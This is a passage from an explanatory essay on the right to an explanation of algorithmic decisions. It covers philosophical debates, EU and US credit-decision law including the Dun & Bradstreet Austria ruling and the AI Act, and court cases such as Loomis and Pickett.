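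Babic and colleagues answer that people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might decide to look only at college grades and an admissions test, and use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented students. This answers Robbins well but gives less support to using unexplained models. A formula with two inputs is interpretable, and the school could publish it. With hundreds of inputs, the weighting becomes opaque, and in a close case like Tom's the weighting itself needs defending.

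People can also recognise a bad consideration without being able to list all the good ones beforehand. A loan officer who reads that the model marked an applicant down for being short knows that something has gone wrong. Robbins accepts that an explanation might reveal a useful new consideration, such as an eye colour that turns out to indicate a disease, but thinks programmers could then add it to an ordinary program. That would work for eye colour, but not for a pattern in a photograph that nobody can put into words. Robbins himself notes that doctors find it difficult to describe what malignant moles look like, and he takes this as a reason not to demand an explanation from software that detects them.

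### Explanations people can act on

Robbins thinks explanations should go mainly to the person using the system, who has the power to overrule it. An applicant who learns that her debts were high for her income would not know whether they were high enough to justify a refusal. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the applicant's position instead and argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them for *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent and advance their own interests within an institution. Self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, planning around them and getting mistakes corrected. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as the criminal justice and welfare systems.

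One of the paper's examples comes from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model for identifying poorly performing teachers. The city used the model's scores in deciding whom to fire, but teachers could find nobody to explain the scores. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

Vredenburgh's view is closer to that of Babic and colleagues than the term "right to explanation" suggests. Like them, Vredenburgh holds that people do not usually need to know the motivating reasons behind a decision. They need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it, which Babic and colleagues would call a justification. They also need to know what someone in their position can generally do to satisfy the rule.

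However, Vredenburgh insists that the stated rule at least approximate the one the institution applies. People who rely on a false explanation may change the wrong things about their lives, or fail to hold anyone to account. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows the value of a true account of the rule. The system took each person's annual income and assumed they had earned it evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other six. The system would assume she had earned about $1,000 every fortnight and send her a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without any explanation of their own notices. Saying that the government is entitled to recover overpayments would have been a reasonable defence of the policy, but it would not have helped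 people correct those mistakes.

Vredenburgh's example of Kyle Behm suggests that people need more than evidence of unfairness to object to a decision. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every employer rejected him, and he learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants in Behm's position would not have known that they had grounds for one. To object, they would need to know why the employers considered the test relevant. Vredenburgh would therefore also give people free expert help, like that of a welfare caseworker. This partly answers the worry that an applicant cannot interpret her own debt ratio.

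The case is least convincing where Vredenburgh argues that explaining algorithms imposes little burden, partly because computer scientists can build simpler versions of complex models. These versions can be unfaithful to the originals. The paper's advice on how to satisfy a rule has a related problem. An applicant would learn what generally makes people repay their loans, but her score may not improve if the bank's model relies on other factors.

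Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may allow only rough explanations, and proposes that the stakes should determine what is acceptable. If a system imposes serious harms or controls access to entitlements, and people have no opportunity to understand how to comply with its rules, institutions should not use it. If the system distributes benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough, provided that everyone is equally well placed to use it.

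Other philosophers are less convinced that people have such a right. *No right to an explanation* argues that there is none in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) proposes a prima facie duty to make algorithms explicable, one that a weightier duty can override. According to Cheon, this duty gives the people who receive decisions grounds for trust and enhances the autonomy of the people who make them.

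### Adequate for whom, and for what

*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) argues that it makes no sense to ask how explainable a system is without naming an audience and a purpose. On this account, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them the information they need to draw the conclusions that the purpose requires. For example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh in it, but not well enough to repair it when it breaks.

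Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model from a military hospital in Beijing, which predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within a year. The model was 88% accurate on patients outside its training data, including some from another city. It adds up just nine inputs, such as the patient's age and activity in particular areas of the brain, so it is easy to follow. Neuroscientists can compare it directly with earlier studies, which makes it highly explainable for research.

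Nobody knows whether the model's predictions would hold up at a hospital where childhood poverty, depression or antidepressant use were more common. All three can affect activity in one of the brain networks that the model relies on. A doctor who also had a blood test result would need to know whether the test reflects the same brain activity that the model measures. If it does, a good result from both is weaker evidence of recovery than if the two are independent. The formula cannot settle either question, because both depend on facts about the brain that are not yet known.

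This partly supports Babic and colleagues, since people can understand a model completely and still not know whether to rely on it. But it also casts doubt on their general claim that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Whether that claim is true may depend on the decision and the person making it.

The main objection to the pragmatic account is that it seems to let anything count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson imagine that the model predicts a patient will not recover from a coma, and that the relatives believe in astrology. If the only purpose is to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, an explanation based on the stars might be a good one. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but point out that an explanation nearly always has the further purpose of giving the relatives a true story. They add that offering relatives only a coherent story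 is arguably paternalistic and potentially manipulative.

Nyrup and Robinson leave it to moral argument to determine which purposes an institution has to serve. A bank might want its explanations to make customers accept refusals quietly, and a soothing letter would then count as an excellent explanation. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that justifications can also be used merely to placate people, and they would reconsider requiring justifications wherever placating people was the best reason to do so.

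### Whether machines face a higher standard

In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that such demands are overblown, because bias and motivated reasoning make human decisions at least as inscrutable as those of AI. Babic and colleagues also compare the human mind to a black box, and cite research suggesting that people overestimate their understanding of other people's decisions more than their understanding of algorithms' decisions.

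If this is right, it is still unclear whether to ask less of machines or more of people. Vredenburgh applies the right to explanation to bureaucracies as well as algorithms, and begins with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns what crime he is accused of. Vredenburgh holds that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, and perhaps stricter because explanations of algorithms are easier to provide.

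Knoks and Slavkovik observe that people apply different standards to people and machines. If someone serves a vegan lunch and says it seemed the right thing to do, guests may readily accept this, but they would be less willing to accept that answer from a machine. There are some good reasons for the difference. People know roughly what other people care about and can guess how they will behave in a new situation. Also, a prejudiced loan officer sees only some of a bank's applicants, while a biased model may assess all of them.

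These reasons do not show that a machine's decision needs a better justification than a person's. An applicant who is refused a loan should get good reasons that apply to her case, whether a person or a model made the decision. But it can be reasonable to require different evidence from the bank for the two kinds of decision. The bank can test a model on altered versions of an application. That would not work with a loan officer who remembered the earlier versions, but the bank can question the officer and hold the officer to the answers.

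## What the law owes a person refused by an algorithm

A bank in the European Union that refuses an applicant may have to explain the decision under three different laws, and an American bank has to give its main reasons. The leading case on what a European explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The case was about a phone contract that cost ten euros a month.

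### The ten-euro phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

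The company had sent CK only a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken EU data protection law, because CK could not understand from this information how it had arrived at her score. The judgment became final, but it did not specify what the company had to disclose. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city decided that the company had done enough, although it had sent her nothing new since the ruling.

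CK challenged the city's decision in the Vienna Administrative Court. The court noticed that Dun & Bradstreet had told her she had very good credit, yet she had been refused the contract on the basis of an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. The company's account could therefore hardly be a true description of that assessment.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert wanted CK to receive the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex, and the mathematical formula for the score. The expert also wanted her to receive the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. With this information, she could have recalculated her score.

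To let her check that the company was telling the truth, the expert also wanted it to list other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list was to cover at least 25 comparable cases and would not be anonymous, according to Richard de la Tour (2024), the Advocate General in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Advocate General gives the CJEU an independent opinion before it rules.

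The Vienna court thought that CK's right would be worthless without a check like this, because any company could otherwise send out false information. But the formula might be a trade secret, and the list would expose other customers' data, so the court asked the CJEU what to do.

### Who makes the decision

CK's claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

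Article 15(1)(h) gives the same person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide this information without being asked, Article 13 when they collect data from the person directly and Article 14 when they get it elsewhere.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision, rejecting the argument that only the lender decides. As Richard de la Tour summarises the ruling, this applies if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

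Without the SCHUFA ruling, the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either the lender or the credit agency. The lender makes the decision but often doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency knows, but could have said that Article 22 did not apply to it. The applicant can now demand the explanation from the agency, which is also why CK's dispute was with Dun & Bradstreet.

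The ruling leaves some doubt about how strongly a lender has to rely on the score for the ruling to apply. A bank that refuses everyone below a fixed score clearly draws strongly on it. A loan officer who reads the score alongside payslips and a letter from the applicant's employer may not, in which case the applicant would have to rely on a different law.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

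Lawyers had disagreed since 2016 about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which can help a court interpret the law but does not create a duty by itself. Article 22, which does create duties, includes rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, but does not mention explanation.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, partly because of timing. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time a company obtains someone's data, usually before it has decided anything, so they can only require a general description of the system. They argued that Article 15 should be read the same way because it uses the same words. Selbst and Powles replied that information is only meaningful if the person can use it to exercise their rights,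 and that a general description often won't be enough.

Richard de la Tour proposed a "functional" reading much like the second view, and the CJEU agreed. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. It cited recital 71 and reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision until they understand the reasons for it.

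This settles the main question, although the sceptics were right that the articles themselves never mention explanation. It also appears to rule out an approach some national courts had taken. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the weights its system used across all cases. CK could not have learned from such weights why she received her particular assessment.

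### What the company has to explain

Under the ruling, the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. The CJEU arrived at this phrase by comparing the GDPR's official translations. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles, and the court treated the versions as complementary. It did the same with "meaningful", which appears as "useful" or "relevant" in some languages and "important" in others, so the information has to be both intelligible and worth having.

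The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand. The CJEU held that a company cannot meet this requirement merely by sending a complex mathematical formula or describing every step of the process in detail. The company has to let the person understand which of their data it used, even if the system is complex.

CK was therefore not entitled to everything on the expert's list as part of her explanation. The ruling does not ban companies from disclosing formulas, and Richard de la Tour thought a company could volunteer one if it also explained the result in plain terms. But most people could not use the formula for a modern credit score, and a company that wanted to be unhelpful might send it instead of a useful explanation.

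The CJEU then suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for three years.

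The suggestion is only an example of what a court could accept, and following it may require more than one counterfactual. To show "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have mattered, the company might have to tell CK about several factors, including those that would have made no difference.

CK also got an answer about the contradiction she had found. If Dun & Bradstreet had never sent her the profile it made for the phone operator, she could demand it as part of her personal data. If the actual assessment differed from the "equal weighting" the company had described, the company had to explain the difference.

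### A true explanation without the means to check it

Richard de la Tour, the CJEU's adviser, proposed that the information be complete enough for the person to verify that it is accurate and that there is "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the company's method and the result. The court did not adopt this part of his opinion. He also said the company should state how it weighted its criteria.

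Neither requirement appears in the ruling. People have a separate right to see their data, so they can check whether the company has the correct date of birth or address. But they have no right to the evidence they would need to check whether the explanation describes what the system did. This gap matters because explanation methods can be inaccurate and companies can choose among them. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the company's account contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a false explanation that fitted the result, she would probably have had no reason to doubt it.

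Verification is then up to a data protection authority or a court. An authority can already demand any information it needs from a company. The CJEU also ruled that a company claiming that part of the explanation is a trade secret or contains other people's data must hand the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

Austrian law generally denied people the right of access if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot decide in advance whether access or secrecy prevails. Richard de la Tour expected real conflicts between the two to be uncommon, since a plain-language explanation rarely reveals an algorithm.

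This is a sensible compromise, but it could leave CK arguing about a formula that the judge has read and she has not. The Vienna court had raised this problem, and had also asked whether the authority or court could use the secret information to check that the company's explanation was accurate. The answer covers only the weighing of interests, but it does not prevent a judge from also checking the explanation, which could be done by recalculating CK's score from the formula and her data.

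The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves national courts to apply it, so the case went back to the court in Vienna to decide what CK should receive. By then more than five years had passed since the Austrian judgment in her favour.

### Two newer European rights

Two later laws cover some applicants whom the GDPR may miss. One is the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which applies to consumer loans but not to mortgages. Under Article 18(8), as Górski describes it, a lender whose credit assessment involves automated processing must give the consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also express their view and ask the lender to review the decision.

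Because the directive uses the word "involves", the applicant does not have to show that the lender drew strongly on a score. A loan officer who also reads payslips would still have to explain the assessment. The directive works through national legislation, and member states had to apply their new rules from 20 November 2026.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation takes about them on the basis of output from certain high-risk AI systems. Recital 171 describes these decisions as based "mainly" on the output, so a person can be involved in making them. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the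 decision.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the applicant can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumer credit assessments that involve automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, including its logic, risks and effects, and a review |
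| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on output from listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

An explanation of the system's role could be useful in itself. An applicant might learn that a person read her file only after the software had recommended refusal, or that nobody read it. The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), holding that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

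However, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right elsewhere. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. This conclusion holds for most consumer loans but may be too broad, since the directive does not cover mortgages and the GDPR does not cover every decision that a person makes using a score. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article will probably have limited practical effect given the GDPR.

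### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, kept 2 August 2026 as the date the Act generally began to apply. But it delayed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. These include credit scoring, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement* (2026).

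The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page for *Article 86* places the article in Chapter IX, with the other remedies, not in Chapter III. The omnibus did not amend it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

An applicant probably cannot use Article 86 of the AI Act yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. Her lawyer could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring, so nobody needs the classification rule to know that Article 86 covers it.

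This reply does not address a second obstacle, which is Article 111(2) on systems already in use. The European Parliament and Council rewrote that article too. If a high-risk system reached the market before the postponed rules take effect in December 2027, the Act covers the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly after that date. This applies to every credit-scoring system in use today. On a literal reading, a bank that keeps its present system unchanged may never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

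The text of the omnibus refers to the whole regulation and makes no exception for remedies. One could argue for a narrower reading, because the stated purpose of the change is to give the suppliers of these systems more time, and explaining a decision to one customer requires no new certificate or redesign. Until a court rules on this, a refused applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

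### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is also considering amendments to the GDPR, in a separate proposal that some people confuse with the AI omnibus. The EU was still negotiating the GDPR proposal in February 2026, when member states received the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The wording that the CJEU interpreted stays in force unless the EU adopts a final version.

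The draft does not amend Article 15(1)(h), so the right to an explanation would remain. It would restate Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. The European Commission had also proposed that a company could call such a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This would make automated refusals easier to defend, though the applicant could still contest the result.

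A less conspicuous change, to the rules on access requests, could matter more to the applicant. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests from people who use them for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might have tried to refuse an applicant on this ground if she mainly wanted evidence for a lawsuit. The Council of the EU draft would instead require the company to show abusive intent. One of its examples is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Under that version, an applicant who wants to know why she was turned down should face little risk of having her request refused.

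### American notices of refusal

The United States has required lenders to give reasons for much longer, and the duty applies whether or not a computer was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal reasons. A lender cannot meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

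The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons for a refusal is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. It has to disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant cannot see what this has to do with repaying a loan. But it does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

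The commentary also addresses whom to compare the applicant with, a problem that later arose with SHAP. A lender that uses a scoring system may pick as its reasons the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. It may instead use the average for all applicants, or another method that gives similar results. The lender's choice of comparison is therefore limited, but the two averages can still produce different reasons for the same refusal.

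The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two guidance circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender cannot use its model's opacity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot tick the nearest box on the bureau's sample form if that box does not reflect the real reason.

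The circulars are easier to withdraw than the rules they interpret, because the bureau can withdraw guidance without the public consultation that a change to a regulation normally needs. It withdrew dozens of guidance documents at once in May 2025, so anyone who wants to rely on a circular should first check that it is still in force. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would still apply to a lender with an opaque model if both circulars were withdrawn.

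### Four kinds of account

The two-factor loan model from earlier shows how well different explanations of a refusal would satisfy these laws. The bank put the applicant's risk of default at 60% because she had both a low income and a missed payment, and it refused anyone above 30%.

The bank could send her the model itself. The CJEU rejected only sending a complex formula without explanation, and a table with four entries is not complex. Adding a sentence that identified her entry and the cutoff would probably satisfy European law. An American bank would still have to give low income and the missed payment as its reasons, but it could take them directly from the table. An interpretable model therefore makes both duties easy to meet, which is a practical argument for using one.

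A feature attribution, such as SHAP's 25 points for each factor, fits the American format better than the European one. The lender can rank the factors and report the top ones, provided the ranking is accurate. In Europe, the applicant would at least learn which of her data counted. But she could not tell from the numbers that removing either factor would have got her the loan, and she probably would not understand "the procedure and principles" from them.

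The bank's choice of comparison could also put it in breach of the law. If it compared her with someone else on a low income, SHAP would give income zero points. A European court would probably not accept the result as an explanation of how the bank used her data, and an American lender that relied on it would have omitted a principal reason for the refusal.

A counterfactual has the best support in the European ruling. The bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had not been low. This is true, and she would understand it at once. In the United States the same sentence would be incomplete, because it leaves out the missed payment, which was just as important. It might also be insufficient in Europe if the bank gave no other counterfactual, since she would not learn that the missed payment mattered.

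A true and intelligible counterfactual about income could also leave the applicant unaware that her race had affected the decision, as the law school experiment showed. The duty to let her understand which of her data the algorithm used should prevent this, so a bank would be wise to list the inputs alongside the counterfactual.

A justification alone would not satisfy European or American law. Suppose the bank wrote that people with low incomes and missed payments often default, and that the law allows it to consider both factors. The letter might defend the bank's policy very well, but unless it also said that these factors led to her refusal, it would not describe the procedure the bank applied, as European law requires, or give the bank's actual reasons, as American law requires. The difference between giving a reason and justifying it is particularly clear in American law, because a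 lender has to disclose a strange reason but does not have to defend it.

### Whether the law requires justification

Górski argues that European law, properly interpreted, requires a justification, and that the right to an explanation therefore covers both a technical account of the refusal and the legal argument for it. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the "significance" and "effects" of the processing as well as its logic, which Górski takes to mean that describing the model is not enough.

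The best evidence for this view comes from guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities have endorsed. Under the guidelines, as Górski quotes them, companies should state which categories of data they use and why they consider those categories pertinent. They should also explain how they build a person's profile and why it is relevant to the decision. Explaining why data are pertinent means giving a reason for using them, which is at least part of a justification. Górski adds that the Berlin data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

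The guidelines are not binding, however, and the CJEU used them more cautiously. It cited a passage under which companies should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision "or the criteria relied on". A company that states its criteria truthfully seems to comply with this even if it doesn't defend them. On that reading, Dun & Bradstreet could give CK her explanation by telling her that it marked her down for her address, without justifying its use of her address.

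The words "actually applied" are also hard to reconcile with Górski's comparison between explanation tools and a judge's passing thoughts. The problem in CK's case was that the company's written account did not match what the system had done. A court that asked only for a convincing justification might have accepted a well-argued letter about the risks of unpaid phone bills, and CK would never have learned how the company assessed her. Górski does not propose dropping the technical account, but the ruling gives it more importance than the argument for justification suggests.

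Górski is more convincing about the law as a whole than about the right to an explanation. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they comply with it. A lender therefore needs a justification for its criteria, which it must produce if an authority investigates or an applicant sues.

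The law does not clearly require the lender to include that justification in its first reply to the applicant. She gets a true account of what the lender did, but it is mostly up to her to notice anything wrong with it and object. If she learns that her address counted against her, she can ask what it has to do with her income and expenses. The lender then has to answer under Article 18(3), and saying that addresses helped the model predict who repays will not justify using hers.

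## What courts need from an algorithm used as evidence or in official decisions

Judges and public officials have a broader and older duty to give reasons than lenders, whose duty to explain a refusal comes from particular statutes. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) sets out several purposes that this broader duty serves, then asks whether explanation software can serve them too.

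### Why officials have to give reasons

One purpose of giving reasons is to improve the decision. A judge who has to write an opinion works more slowly and may discover that the result they favoured is hard to defend. Giving reasons also shows respect, because it treats the person affected as someone who can think about the decision and object to it. Reasons are part of due process, the fair procedure a state must follow before it takes away someone's liberty or property, since people cannot answer a case they do not know. They also support the institution's authority, because people accept its decisions more readily and lawyers can predict how it will treat the next case.

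The law does not always require reasons. Juries usually give none, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suggest that this is tolerable partly because jurors must talk to one another and agree. They infer that the duty to give reasons mainly serves to restrain human discretion.

If so, a computed explanation is a poor substitute. Calculating SHAP values for a risk score does not improve the score, because the model computes it the same way whether or not anyone will ask for an explanation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also doubt that a machine's output can express respect. On due process, they think explanation tools supply clues that an expert would have to follow up, so the tools are of limited use to a layperson preparing an appeal.

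They think these tools serve only authority well, and this worries them because an explanation can increase trust in a system that does not deserve it. They cite a review of research up to 2017 that found a sharp rise in work on persuading users and winning their trust, but no rise in work on transparency. But the same review also found a sharp rise in work on helping users make good decisions, so the trend is less worrying than they suggest.

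The argument about better decisions also seems hasty, because an official who has to sign the explanation and send it to someone may notice that it makes no sense. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow that explanations might affect the people around a system in this way, but want evidence that it happens. In the court cases below, the people affected mostly asked instead to see how the system worked and to have their own expert check it.

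### A secret risk score at sentencing

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool described earlier, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

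Loomis could see his scores and the answers on his questionnaire. The company that made COMPAS would not disclose how it weighted the answers or turned them into scores. Loomis argued that this secrecy breached his right to a sentence based on accurate information, that the scores described groups of offenders and not him, and that the tool improperly took account of his sex.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check his criminal record and the answers on the form, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons and would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. But it limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every sentencing report that includes a score must also carry written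 warnings:

- the company keeps its method secret;
- the scores are based on group data and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk;
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had validated it on people in Wisconsin;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

The right to check the answers lets a defendant catch typing errors. But the score could still be wrong even if every answer is correct, because of a programming error or because the weights suit a different population. Loomis had no way to check for either problem. The warnings do not solve this, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased and is untested locally has good reason to distrust it but does not know whether to adjust it a little or ignore it.

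The limits on use are also hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison but not to decide whether to imprison someone, and the two uses look very much alike. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

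Loomis would have learned something from a list of the answers that raised his score most, but the list would not have addressed his complaint about accuracy. To assess accuracy, he needed a study of how often people in Wisconsin with scores like his went on to reoffend, and access to the method so that an expert could check the calculation.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

A year later, a federal court in Texas took secrecy more seriously. Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low ratings. It bought the estimates from the software company SAS, which treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. The district did not check the estimates itself.

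In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers received their scores and a general description of the method. Their expert testified that nobody could verify or reproduce a score without the equations, the code and the company's rules for handling data. The court held that teachers with a legal right to continued employment could take their due process claim to trial. They were entitled to a meaningful chance to show that their scores were wrong, and the court thought they did not have one.

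The scores also depended on one another. If a clerk had credited a teacher with the wrong pupils, correcting the mistake meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores. The district was therefore reluctant to correct errors promptly. This dependence also limited what an explanation could do for an individual teacher, because even with the exact formula she could not recompute her score without data about everyone else's pupils.

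The court let SAS keep its secrets. It observed that if a public body bases important employment decisions on secret algorithms that people cannot challenge, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. The public body can then either buy a system it is able to disclose or stop using the scores for dismissals. The CJEU later took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, leaving a judge to decide how much of the secret the person can see.

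The ruling was a partial victory for the teachers. The court rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use fairly crude tools. It never held a trial on the due process claim. The district settled later in 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

Oddly, teachers at risk of losing their jobs seemed to have a stronger right to check a score than a man facing six years in prison. The best explanation is probably that the Wisconsin court believed the score had made no difference to the sentence, whereas a low score in Houston could get a teacher fired. If so, a court should first find out how much the official relied on the algorithm. That is difficult because a judge who has seen a high score may sincerely but wrongly believe that it changed nothing.

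### Air passengers and self-learning systems

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the CJEU came closer to requiring that people be able to understand an individual result. Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger details, such as itineraries and payment methods, to a national police unit. The unit compares them with police databases and with "pre-determined" criteria meant to pick out unknown terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

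The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that criteria are not pre-determined if a machine learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. This could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court, especially if they wanted to challenge the result as discriminatory.

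It is not entirely clear whether police may use a model that engineers train once, review and then leave unchanged. Such a model does not rewrite its own criteria, so the first objection does not apply. But if it is a large neural network, nobody can easily state its criteria, so the second objection, about opacity, still applies. That objection is probably enough to exclude it, given what the court went on to say about disclosure.

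A passenger does not necessarily have a right to see the criteria when the authorities first deal with the case, since criminals could use them to avoid detection. However, the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine both, so someone must be able to state the criteria. The passenger must also be able to examine both, unless this would threaten state security.

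The court also had practical reason for caution, because at least five out of every six people whom the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The directive requires an officer to review each match individually. Knowing why the program flagged someone helps the officer as well as the passenger. If the reason was an unusual route, for example, the officer can check whether the passenger was visiting relatives.

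### The source code behind a DNA match

Algorithms also produce evidence that prosecutors use at trial. If several people have handled a gun, a swab from it contains a mixture of their DNA, often in tiny amounts, and a human analyst may be unable to separate the profiles. Programs for *probabilistic genotyping* instead calculate a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | an unknown person contributed instead)

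A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not, which is different from odds of 1,000 to 1 that he contributed. If the other evidence made him one of 10,000 equally likely people, the DNA evidence would raise the probability from 0.01% to only about 9%. A fault in the program that doubled or halved the ratio could therefore matter greatly in a weak case, and nobody would notice it from the number alone.

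*State v. Pickett* (2021) arose from a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, to link Corey Pickett to items the police had recovered. His lawyers wanted their experts to read the program's source code before a hearing on whether scientists generally accept the method. Cybergenetics offered to let the experts inspect the code if they took only handwritten notes and accepted a $1 million penalty for any leak. The program has about 170,000 lines, and its developer estimated that reading them at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

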